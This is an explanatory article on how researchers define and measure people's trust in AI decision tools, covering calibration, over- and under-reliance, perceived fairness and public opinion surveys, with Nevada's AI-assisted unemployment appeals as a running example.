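# Trust in AI decisions: calibration, perceived fairness, over-trust and distrust

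## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and public administration study how far people trust AI systems that advise them or decide about them, what people do as a result, and whether that trust matches how well the systems work. Engineers and psychologists first studied the problem in cockpits, on ships and in factories, where an operator had to judge when to leave a machine running and when to take over. It now also arises in medicine, policing and benefit offices, where the decision often affects someone who has no means of taking over.

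### Users and decision subjects

In March 2026 Nevada's employment agency was preparing to use a Google-run AI tool on appeals over unemployment benefits. A state employee acting as a kind of referee would still hold a hearing where all sides present evidence, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The tool would then process the material from the hearing, check it against state law and produce a ruling, which the referee must sign. The agency does not need claimants' consent. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, objected in an opinion column, The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, that claimants cannot opt out and may never learn that AI played a part.

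The referee is a user, a person who receives AI advice and makes the final decision. The claimant is a decision subject, the person the decision is about. The referee sees the draft, can compare it with the evidence and can refuse to sign it, while the claimant sees the result and depends on it for income. An automated decision is one that software makes wholly or largely. Whether the ruling counts as one depends on how substantial the referee's review is in practice. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, maintains that the tool does not make the final decisions.

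Some systems have decision subjects but no user in this sense. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model that estimates the risk of fraud in requests for an advance on a first benefit payment. Requests with a high estimated risk go to an employee, who approves or declines them. The department also mixes in requests from a control group to guard against bias. According to the department's published record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the employee receives no risk rating and does not know that the model made the referral. The employee therefore cannot trust or distrust the model's advice. The model still affects claimants. When an employee approves a flagged request, the claimant waits a median of one day longer than people whose requests went through automatically.

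### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the research on users builds on *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work from aviation, shipping and industry. The review defines trust as someone's attitude that an agent, either a machine or another human, will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. A referee would therefore have no need to trust a tool if they had an answer key for every appeal, or if they had nothing to lose from the tool's mistakes.

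Other scholars had defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, or as the exposed position a person ends up in after acting. Lee and See reconcile these definitions with a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. A referee might believe that the tool usually finds the right statute, feel confident about the next draft, and intend to sign it after a quick read, but relies on the tool only when signing.

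Separating trust from reliance matters in practice because workload and a person's confidence in their own skill also affect behaviour. A researcher who counted every signature as trust would misclassify a referee who signed because they were tired. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may place little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. A referee with a stack of overdue appeals and a manager's instruction to use the tool could be in that position.

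People can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See observe that operators may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The same could happen in Nevada, where officials told The Nevada Independent that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes and that human review would add 10 to 30 more, while an appeal without AI takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours. A referee who trusted the tool completely would still finish the simplest appeals sooner without it.

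People can accept a tool without relying on it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions about whether the state should intervene in a family. The caseworkers focused on very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score disagreed with their own view, they attributed the difference to the algorithm's heavy use of historical data and lack of context, and they seldom changed their decision to match the score. The researchers found no resistance in principle to the tool, but this acceptance does not show whether the caseworkers trusted it.

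Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system. It is how well the system performs the task that people trust it with, and it can differ from one task to the next. Users seldom observe it directly, so they infer it from other information, which Lee and See sort into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does, including its record of success. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are now using it for that. A referee might know that the tool did well on old appeals, understand roughly how it matches facts to statutes, or have heard only that the agency bought it to clear a backlog. Lee and See argue that trust based on only one of these kinds is more fragile than trust based on several, because a single bad surprise can remove its whole basis.

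### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and the system's capabilities. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it matches capability. Above the diagonal is over-trust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, and below it is distrust, where trust falls short. Suppose a tool drafts 90 rulings in 100 correctly. A referee who expects about 90 correct drafts is well calibrated, one who expects 99 over-trusts the tool, and one who expects 60 distrusts it, even though 60 may sound fairly confident. Distrust is relative to the system's capabilities, so being wary of a bad tool is good calibration.

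Resolution describes how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A person can have poor resolution and still be well calibrated on average. Suppose a tool gets 60 drafts in 100 right in its first version and 95 after an update, while a referee's expectation rises only from 75 to 80. The referee over-trusted the first version by 15 points and distrusts the second by 15, so the errors cancel and the expected and actual averages are both 77.5. The referee's resolution is poor because trust rose by only 5 points when capability rose by 35.

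Specificity concerns what exactly a person trusts. A person with high functional specificity trusts different parts of a system to different degrees. When Nevada's agency tested its tool on old appeals, it sometimes referred to the wrong state law and was not gathering information from all the documents in a case. Sewell told The Nevada Independent that both faults had been fixed. During the tests, a referee with high functional specificity would have checked the citations and the list of documents closely and spent less time on parts such as the summary of the testimony. A referee with low functional specificity would have held one general opinion of the tool and read every part of the draft with the same degree of care.

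Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in a tool's reliability over time and across circumstances. If the legislature changes the eligibility rules in July and the tool applies the old ones until it is updated in September, a referee's trust with high temporal specificity drops for those weeks and then recovers. With low temporal specificity, trust follows only the tool's long-run record, which two bad months may hardly affect.

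A user whose trust is well calibrated can still rely on a tool badly, because trust is a general expectation and the user has to act on one case at a time. Take the tool that is right 90 times in 100. A referee who signs all 100 of its draft rulings will approve 10 bad ones. A referee who knows the exact error rate, and so signs 90 drafts at random and rejects the other 10, will on average still approve 9 bad rulings and also reject 9 good ones. Knowing how much to trust the tool does not help here, because the referee cannot tell which drafts are bad. Raees and Papangelis therefore treat appropriate reliance as separate from trust. It requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure that ability.

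In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) accept that calibration is useful where the problem is well defined, but argue that researchers have stretched the concept too far. They trace it to the design of automated systems for industrial and other workplaces. Judging whether trust matches trustworthiness requires a way of knowing which outputs are correct, and a standard of correctness that doesn't change. In their example, a hiker at a fork in the trail follows an AI recommendation to take the shorter path. The recommendation is accurate, but the path has no shelter, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and is hurt. Asking whether the hiker's trust was calibrated misses the problem, which is that the hiker perhaps should never have been looking for the shortest path.

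Benefit appeals fall somewhere in between. Statutes fix much of the answer, but a referee also has to weigh conflicting testimony, and two careful referees might disagree. Nevada's contract with Google requires a 90 percent success rate, where success means that state workers judged the tool's decision correct. This test is sensible and probably the only one available, but it measures agreement with the agency's own staff. If the staff tend to make the same mistake, the tool can score well while repeating it.

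### Misuse and disuse

The idea that people can err in two directions goes back to a 1997 paper by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley of the Honeywell Technology Center. They called excessive reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect or underuse of it "disuse". They used a third term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. In their account, abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

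Lee and See give examples of each error. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Research on AI advice has mostly replaced the two terms with over-reliance and under-reliance. Users over-rely when they follow advice that is wrong or worse than their own judgement, and under-rely when they reject advice that would have helped.

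Over-trust may lead to over-reliance and distrust to under-reliance, but the attitude and the behaviour need separate evidence. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told The Nevada Independent that reviewers could place too much trust in the tool's decisions, which is a concern about attitude. Showing over-reliance would require finding wrong drafts that referees had signed. Under-reliance also has more than one cause. Some people prefer a human to an algorithm that is just as good, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion.

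### Perceived fairness and the decision subject's distrust

These terms all apply to people who can choose whether to use automation. Parasuraman and Riley define use as an operator voluntarily activating or disengaging automation, and misuse and disuse are bad choices about when to do so. A benefit claimant doesn't have that choice but can judge the decision, so much of the research on decision subjects is about perceived fairness. This is how fair people judge a decision or its procedure to be, regardless of its measured fairness.

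Psychologists who study workplace justice divide perceived fairness into four components. Distributive justice concerns the outcome, so a Nevada claimant may ask whether the ruling gives what the facts warrant and whether people in the same situation got the same result. Procedural justice depends on whether the claimant could present evidence, whether the rules were applied consistently, and whether there is a way to correct a mistake. Informational justice depends on whether the explanation for the decision is honest and detailed enough to follow. Interpersonal justice depends on whether officials treated the claimant with courtesy and respect.

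These judgements can differ, so someone who loses an appeal may think the result was wrong but the hearing was perfectly fair. An AI tool may also affect one component and not another. In Nevada, a human referee still conducts the hearing, so the claimant's treatment need not change, but the procedure changes considerably once software drafts the ruling. If claimants were asked only whether the process was "fair", they would be answering several questions at once.

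Perceived fairness also differs from trust. Trust is an expectation about what a system will do, whereas a fairness judgement usually concerns a decision or procedure the person already knows about. A decision subject often knows very little about the system itself. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) stress that trust in AI also depends on the institution behind it. For instance, trust in a diagnostic tool may come partly from trust in the health system. Similarly, a claimant who has never seen a tool's output may be judging the employment agency rather than the tool.

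A user who distrusts an AI system's draft can set it aside, but decision subjects usually cannot refuse the system. They may instead appeal, complain or not apply at all. In South Africa, a think tank, the Institute for Economic Justice, and a civil society movement, #PayTheGrants, brought a collective court challenge to the automated vetting of applicants for a social grant. The High Court found the vetting system unconstitutional and invalid. The government appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), and the case was due to go to the Supreme Court of Appeal.

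Appeals and decisions not to apply are harder to interpret than a user's rejection of advice. People also appeal against human decisions, often simply because they think the answer is wrong. In Nevada, the tool is used only after a claimant has appealed, so the appeal cannot express distrust of it. British claimants can appeal against a refused advance, but DWP has no separate route for contesting the model's part in it. Non-application is even harder to interpret. A person who doesn't apply because they expect a computer to turn them down leaves no record, and can't be told apart from someone who never heard of the benefit. Accepting a refusal isn't clear evidence of trust either, since the claimant may believe it was right or may see no point in contesting it.

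## How researchers measure whether trust is calibrated

Most experiments on AI advice measure behaviour, because researchers can count how often people follow a recommendation and check whether it was right each time. These counts measure reliance, but they are a less certain measure of trust, because the trust people report is only loosely related to their behaviour.

### Own answer, advice, final answer

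In the standard experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's recommendation and then gives a final answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used this design with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

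Unless researchers record a participant's answer before showing the AI's advice, they can't tell whether the advice changed it. A participant who agrees with the AI that a review is fake may have followed the AI or may have thought so from the start.

A person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers classify these combinations in three competing ways, known as the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views.

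| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
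| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Ten of the 22 experiments use the traditional labels, which don't depend on the participant's first answer. Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness view. It excludes cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the participant relied on the AI or on themselves. On this view, users over-rely when they give up a right answer for wrong advice, and under-rely when they keep a wrong answer despite right advice. The remaining two experiments use the dominance view, which classifies reliance by whether the AI's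 influence helped or harmed the decision. Its label for a switch from a wrong answer to right advice is "beneficial over-reliance", although the switch counts as a success on the other two views.

Schemmer and colleagues summarise a user's behaviour in two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times the user switched to right advice ÷ times the user started out wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = times the user kept a right answer ÷ times the user started out right and the advice was wrong.

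A perfect user scores 1 on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse, so neither ratio is very informative without the other.

In the hotel experiment, participants who saw only the verdict had a RAIR of 30 percent and an RSR of 72 percent. They switched to right advice 30 percent of the time and to wrong advice 28 percent of the time, so they usually kept their own answers and could barely tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues, however, took the RSR as a sign that people could often recognise wrong advice. With highlighted words, the switching rates were 39 percent for right advice and 31 percent for wrong advice. That gap is wider, but the rise in RAIR was only just statistically significant.

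Some changes to a system raise one ratio and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but a lower RSR than no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, with a range of 0.3 to 32.9 percent for the gain in RAIR. The pattern would fit if examples made people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right.

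If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their overall rate of appropriate reliance, even if they don't get better at spotting its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised this rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper therefore warns against treating the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

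The choice of participants and tasks limits all of these measures. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used novices, mostly online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. An experienced benefit appeals referee may know where a tool tends to go wrong, but a crowd worker looking at hotel reviews for the first time does not. In most tasks, there was also a fixed right answer, and people could only accept or reject the advice. That format doesn't work well for a long draft ruling, which may be sound in some parts and not in others.

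### How often people follow advice, and when

Even with good data, the usual definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same people. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. That suggests under-reliance, because always following the AI would have improved their results. Yet most of their errors came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance under the traditional definition.

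Suppose a referee and an AI tool each answer yes or no in 100 benefit appeals with known right answers. Alone, the referee gets 70 right and the tool gets 80. Both are right in 60 appeals and both are wrong in 10. They disagree in the other 30, and those are the only appeals where it matters whose answer the referee chooses.

The referee can distinguish two types of appeal among the 30 disagreements. The tool is right in 18 of the 20 appeals that depend on dates and earnings (type A), but in only 2 of the 10 that depend on conflicting testimony (type B). The best policy is to follow the tool in every type A appeal and ignore it in every type B appeal. This gives 18 right answers in type A and 8 in type B, for a total of 86 with the 60 shared right answers.

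Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the user goes with the AI. Under the best policy, it is 20 out of 30. A user above that level over-relies, and a user below it under-relies. The framework also sets two reference scores. The rational baseline is the best score possible for someone who must always choose the same side, which here is 80, from always following the tool. The rational benchmark is the best score possible for someone who makes full use of the information in each case, which here is 86. Combining the referee and the tool can therefore add at most 6 to the baseline score.

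Another referee follows the tool in 14 type A appeals and 6 type B appeals, picked at random within each type. The reliance level is again 20 out of 30, which is ideal, but on average this referee gets only 13.2 of the type A disagreements and 4.4 of the type B ones right, for a total score of 77.6.

Guo and colleagues split the lost points into two parts by calculating the best score anyone could reach while following the AI as often as this user does. Reliance loss is the benchmark minus that score, and discrimination loss is that score minus the user's actual score. This referee could have scored 86, the same as the benchmark, at the same reliance level, so the reliance loss is zero and all 8.4 lost points are discrimination loss. The framework divides each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which gives a discrimination loss of 1.4. If the two losses total more than 1, the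 user did worse than the baseline.

| Referee's policy in disagreements | Reliance level | Score | Reliance loss (points) | Discrimination loss (points) | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the tool | 0% | 70 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always follow the tool | 100% | 80 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Follow it in 14 A and 6 B, at random | 67% | 77.6 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Follow it in all A and no B | 67% | 86 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

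The referee who always follows the tool over-relies as much as anyone can, and still beats the one whose reliance level is perfect.

The same example shows the contradiction. The referee's final score of 77.6 lies between the referee's 70 alone and the tool's 80, so the referee seems to under-rely on the tool. But of the 22.4 wrong final answers, 16.2 match wrong advice and only 6.2 come from rejecting right advice, so the referee also seems to over-rely. In ten of those 16.2 appeals, the referee and the tool made the same mistake, so choosing between them could not have helped. The referee follows the tool the right number of times, but sometimes in the wrong appeals.

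Even the rate of over-reliance depends on the definition. This referee accepts 81 percent of the tool's wrong recommendations. The rate falls to 62 percent if we leave out the appeals where the referee and the tool were both wrong, as Schemmer and colleagues do. It falls to 21 percent under a formula in Raees and Papangelis's review, which divides the same errors by all 30 disagreements. Rates of over-reliance from different experiments are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

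The last row of the table shows that even the best possible policy has a RAIR of 0.90 and an RSR of 0.80. The tool is wrong in two type A appeals and right in two type B appeals, and the referee cannot distinguish these four from other appeals of the same type. Ratios based on outcomes count them as errors of reliance, although the referee made the best choice available.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three earlier experiments. In one, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this hurt their performance very little. Most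 of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Lowering people's general trust in the AI would therefore have fixed only the smaller problem.

In another experiment, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was far better at the task than they were. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, so even an ideal user had little to gain from using their own judgement. When people fail to beat the AI in such a setting, we learn almost nothing about how well they use advice.

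One weakness of the framework is that researchers have to estimate the benchmark. When every case is different, as with written reviews, the main method that Guo and colleagues use assumes the ideal user already knows which answer is right in each case. Applied to the 100 appeals, it would put the benchmark at 90 instead of 86 and make the referee's discrimination loss look larger than it is. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious method that groups similar cases, and report that their conclusions held. The framework also assumes that users pick either their own answer or the AI's, but someone estimating a sum of money might settle on a figure in between.

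### Reported trust and actual behaviour

None of these measures requires asking people about their trust. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) collected such measures along with people's own reports of trust. They asked 300 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to judge from records whether 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave advice, which was wrong in four cases. Afterwards, the participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the AI.

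People's reported trust had a correlation of 0.25 both with how often they agreed with the AI and with how often they changed their minds to match it, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Reported trust accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in agreement. The two behavioural measures had a correlation of 0.70 with each other.

Agreement is a poor sign of trust partly because a participant whose own first answers usually match the AI's will have a high agreement rate whatever they think of the system. Reported trust can also vary while behaviour stays the same. Participants who thought they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI, but relied on it about as much as everyone else. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel experiment, by contrast, the group shown highlighted words followed correct advice more often, although the two groups' average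 trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation, 0.425, between people's self-rated reliance on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation may be higher because the questionnaire covered intentions as well as trust, and an intention to rely on an AI is closer to behaviour than a general attitude is. Self-rated reliance still accounted for only 18 percent of the differences in how often people followed the advice.

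These correlations may not be exact. Fifteen decisions give only a rough picture of a person's habits, and Spillner and colleagues' participants received a flat payment, so they had nothing at stake. Having to answer before seeing the advice may also have changed their behaviour, since participants who did so accepted wrong advice more often than those who saw it immediately. But these problems are unlikely to hide a near-perfect relationship, so it seems safe to conclude that trust and reliance need separate measures.

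A correlation between trust and reliance also can't show whether trust is calibrated. Everyone in Spillner and colleagues' experiment used a system with the same accuracy, so the results couldn't show whether trust would have risen with a better system or fallen with a worse one. The direct test is to vary the system's quality and see whether people respond. According to Benk and Sokol, researchers who run this test usually measure reliance as the response, so they again have to infer an attitude from behaviour.

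Behavioural measures are mostly unavailable for the people an AI decision affects. A claimant, for example, gives no final answer to compare with the AI's, so questionnaires are often the only evidence. Among users, questionnaire answers correlate only weakly with behaviour, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on them here too.

### Decisions without a known right answer

Scoring reliance requires a known right answer, so Benk and Sokol's objection to calibration applies to these measures too. They use a distinction from decision theory between small worlds, where someone could in principle list all the relevant possibilities and their consequences, and large worlds, where some of these are unknown or unknowable. Guo and colleagues' framework assumes known payoffs and an ideal decision-maker who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. In Benk and Sokol's view, it works only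 once the decision problem is settled. They add that an AI may change what its user wants, and so change the standard for judging its advice.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers can call a decision flawed only if the participant had enough information to work out what a good decision was. Participants need to know the available actions, the possible states of the world, how the information they see relates to those states, and how the researcher will score the result.

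This standard doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has decided well even if the day stays dry. The researcher should compare the choice with the best choice given the forecast, without using hindsight. This answers part of Benk and Sokol's objection, since the standard works even when the outcome is uncertain, but it doesn't help when nobody can list the possible outcomes or agree on what each is worth.

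The scoring rule affects whether researchers judge people's reliance on an AI to be appropriate. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, a traveller gains 50 cents for booking a flight that leaves on time and loses a dollar for booking one that is late. Turning down a flight costs 50 cents if it would have been on time and earns 80 cents if it would have been late. With these payoffs, the traveller should refuse any flight with more than about a 36 percent chance of delay. If an AI predicts that a flight will be on time and the true chance of delay is 40 percent, the AI is probably right, but the traveller should still turn the flight down. A researcher who only checked whether people followed correct predictions would record under-reliance whenever a traveller refused such a flight and it left on time.

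In benefit appeals, the equivalent question is how much worse it is to refuse someone who is entitled to support than to pay someone who isn't. Referees, claimants and legislators may disagree, and counting correct predictions can't resolve the disagreement. A researcher can assign values to the two errors for an experiment, but any finding of over-reliance then depends on those values.

Few experiments meet the standard that Hullman and colleagues propose. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021, and 39 of these involved decisions that a researcher could score. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best choice in at least one version of the experiment. Only 7 of the 39 scored participants by the same rule that determined their pay. The hotel experiment came too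 late for this sample, but it seems to have the same problem. Its AI was 86 percent accurate in general but right on only half of the reviews that participants saw, because the researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts. Participants received no accuracy figure and only two practice reviews with feedback, so even a perfectly rational person would have had little basis for deciding when to switch.

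Such experiments are still useful. If people randomly assigned to receive AI advice make more accurate decisions than people without it, the advice improved accuracy, whatever the participants knew about the scoring. But the further claim that people trusted the AI too much or too little becomes doubtful.

When no scoring rule is possible, Hullman and colleagues think researchers should describe what people do without judging it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) is roughly this kind of research. It examines how people choose between AI advisers that share their conclusions and advisers that share their reasoning on personal and moral questions, which may have no single correct answer. Benk and Sokol think treating such work as merely descriptive excludes the situations that matter most. They would rather judge the process, by asking whether someone framed a decision in a way that reflected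 their goals and chose a suitable strategy. They have not yet proposed a way to measure this, and they concede that most people will find it absurd to call a decision successful after it has led to an injury.

Their objection therefore limits where the reliance measures apply, but it provides no alternative to them. In a benefit appeal, a researcher can measure how often referees catch a citation to the wrong law. But if a referee defers to the tool on whose testimony to believe, and nobody can check the answer, a reliance ratio can't show that the trust was misplaced.

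## What surveys say about trust in AI decisions

Most evidence about people's trust in AI decisions about them comes from opinion surveys, and many of these ask only about AI in general. Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 studies, 99 of which dealt with AI as a whole. Surveys that ask about a specific decision are more useful here, because people's answers vary with the decision and with AI's role in it.

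### Hiring, health care and benefits

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, which the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The researchers randomly gave each person a description of one kind of AI and asked how willing they were to trust it. Among people asked about AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, 52 percent were willing to trust it, compared with 45 percent for AI in general, 44 percent for generative AI, and 42 percent for AI that helps managers hire and promote people. Health care was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries.

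In both the medical and the hiring description, a human makes the decision with AI advice. Respondents aren't told whether to imagine making that decision or receiving it. Gillespie and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, shown by relying on a system's output or sharing information with it. In hiring, a manager can rely on a ranking of applicants, while an applicant can only share information, such as a CV. The 42 percent may therefore combine the views of people who imagined making the decision and people who imagined receiving it.

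Employees in the same survey also chose the division of labour between humans and AI that they found most acceptable for managerial decisions such as hiring, promotions and pay rises. Forty-five percent chose 75 percent human and 25 percent AI, 29 percent preferred an even split, 14 percent wanted no AI, and 12 percent wanted AI to have most or all of the say.

The best recent source on AI decisions in government is the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), which reports a 2025 survey of people in the OECD's mostly rich member countries. Respondents considered how government agencies could use AI in future and rated their confidence in six outcomes from 0 to 10, with 6 or more counted as confident. Forty-three percent were confident that AI would bring services better tailored to individual needs, but only 35 percent were confident that it would treat people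 fairly and without bias. People split almost evenly on whether humans would keep the final say in critical areas, with 37 percent confident and 36 percent not.

An earlier OECD survey, from 2024, covered the use of AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes, which is closer to the kind of decision Nevada's claimants face. Forty percent of respondents thought this was good for the people using the programmes, 25 percent thought it was not, and 30 percent were uncertain. Forty-four percent were confident that governments would use AI to assess applications only when doing so was safe and trustworthy.

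### Swiss opinion before and after ChatGPT

These surveys all either involve a human in the decision or give little detail about who decides. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked directly about automated decisions. They surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and a separate sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023, after it. They weighted both samples to match the Swiss population by age, gender, language region, education and political orientation.

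Respondents considered seven decisions:

- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting a liability insurance premium
- granting a loan
- diagnosing a patient
- choosing applicants for a job interview
- ending a course of medical therapy
- releasing a prisoner

For each decision, respondents rated how acceptable it would be "if this decision was made by an AI system", then chose the best way to make the decision.

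| Average across the seven decisions | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decision "not acceptable at all" | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| AI decision "definitely acceptable" | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Best way: human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Best way: human decides, AI advises | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Best way: AI decides, human checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| Best way: AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Outright rejection rose by about 6 points, while the milder answers hardly changed. Acceptance, which combines the two favourable answers, fell from about 36 to 32 percent. Baumann and colleagues' summary figure shows a statistically significant drop for four of the seven decisions, although their text gives five. The share of people who wanted a human to act alone grew by 7.5 points, but two-thirds still wanted some combination of human and AI.

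Acceptance varied widely around these averages, depending on the decision. It was highest for detecting fake news and setting insurance premiums, and lowest for releasing prisoners, ending therapy and hiring. By 2023, about 40 percent wanted only humans to handle the most serious decisions, including hiring and medical diagnosis. In the Melbourne survey, by contrast, only 14 percent of employees wanted no AI in managerial decisions. The two surveys asked different populations different questions. The Melbourne survey offered a choice between percentages of AI involvement, which makes a small role for AI look like a modest compromise, whereas the Swiss survey first asked people to imagine an AI system making the decision.

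The timing suggests that generative AI contributed to the fall, and the share of Swiss news articles mentioning AI roughly tripled over the period. But the survey had no comparison group unexposed to the boom, and other events in those 17 months could have affected opinion. It is also a little odd that chatbots would change people's views of AI decisions about parole or insurance premiums. Baumann and colleagues suggest that people's idea of what counts as AI may have changed. If so, the two samples were judging somewhat different things, even though both had read the same definition.

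The polling company Ipsos also found a sudden shift in attitudes between the 2022 and 2023 waves of its annual survey, the AI Monitor. Attitudes across the countries it covers have moved much less since then, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026).

### Richer and poorer countries

In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, people in emerging economies reported more trust in AI than people in advanced ones, with averages of 57 and 39 percent. Individual countries ranged from 79 percent in Nigeria to 25 percent in Finland. The two groups were about equally concerned about AI's risks (78 percent in emerging economies and 79 percent in advanced ones), but they differed on its benefits. Ninety percent of people in emerging economies expected AI to bring benefits, compared with 79 percent in advanced economies, and they were also more likely to have already seen some.

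Ipsos found a similar pattern in its 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, summarised in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Southeast Asian countries were among the most optimistic, while North America and Europe were more sceptical. Overall, 59 percent agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52 percent said these products made them nervous. A year later, Ipsos (2026) found that people in 17 of the 28 countries surveyed in both years were less likely to think that AI brings more benefits than drawbacks.

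Some of the regional gap may come from how pollsters find respondents. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach younger, more urban and more educated people, and in the Melbourne survey this was especially true of Nigeria. Stanford HAI notes that the differences between countries remain after adjusting for age and education. But that adjustment can't add the views of people who are not online, so Nigeria's 79 percent probably describes its internet users better than the country as a whole.

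### The system and the institution behind it

People may trust a system because they trust whoever runs it. Gillespie and colleagues asked how confident people were that various institutions would develop and use AI in the public's best interests. In advanced economies, at least 78 percent had moderate or high confidence in universities and health care organisations, compared with 64 percent for big technology companies and 58 percent for the national government. This may partly explain why people trust medical AI more than hiring AI.

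The researchers also built a statistical model of what predicts trust in AI. The strongest predictor, with a weight of 0.62, combined confidence in institutions with the belief that current laws make AI safe. Expected benefits had a weight of 0.23, knowledge of AI 0.11 and concern about risks −0.08. These are associations between answers to one questionnaire, so they can't show that better laws would raise trust. Someone who tends to see things favourably would score high on several of these measures at once.

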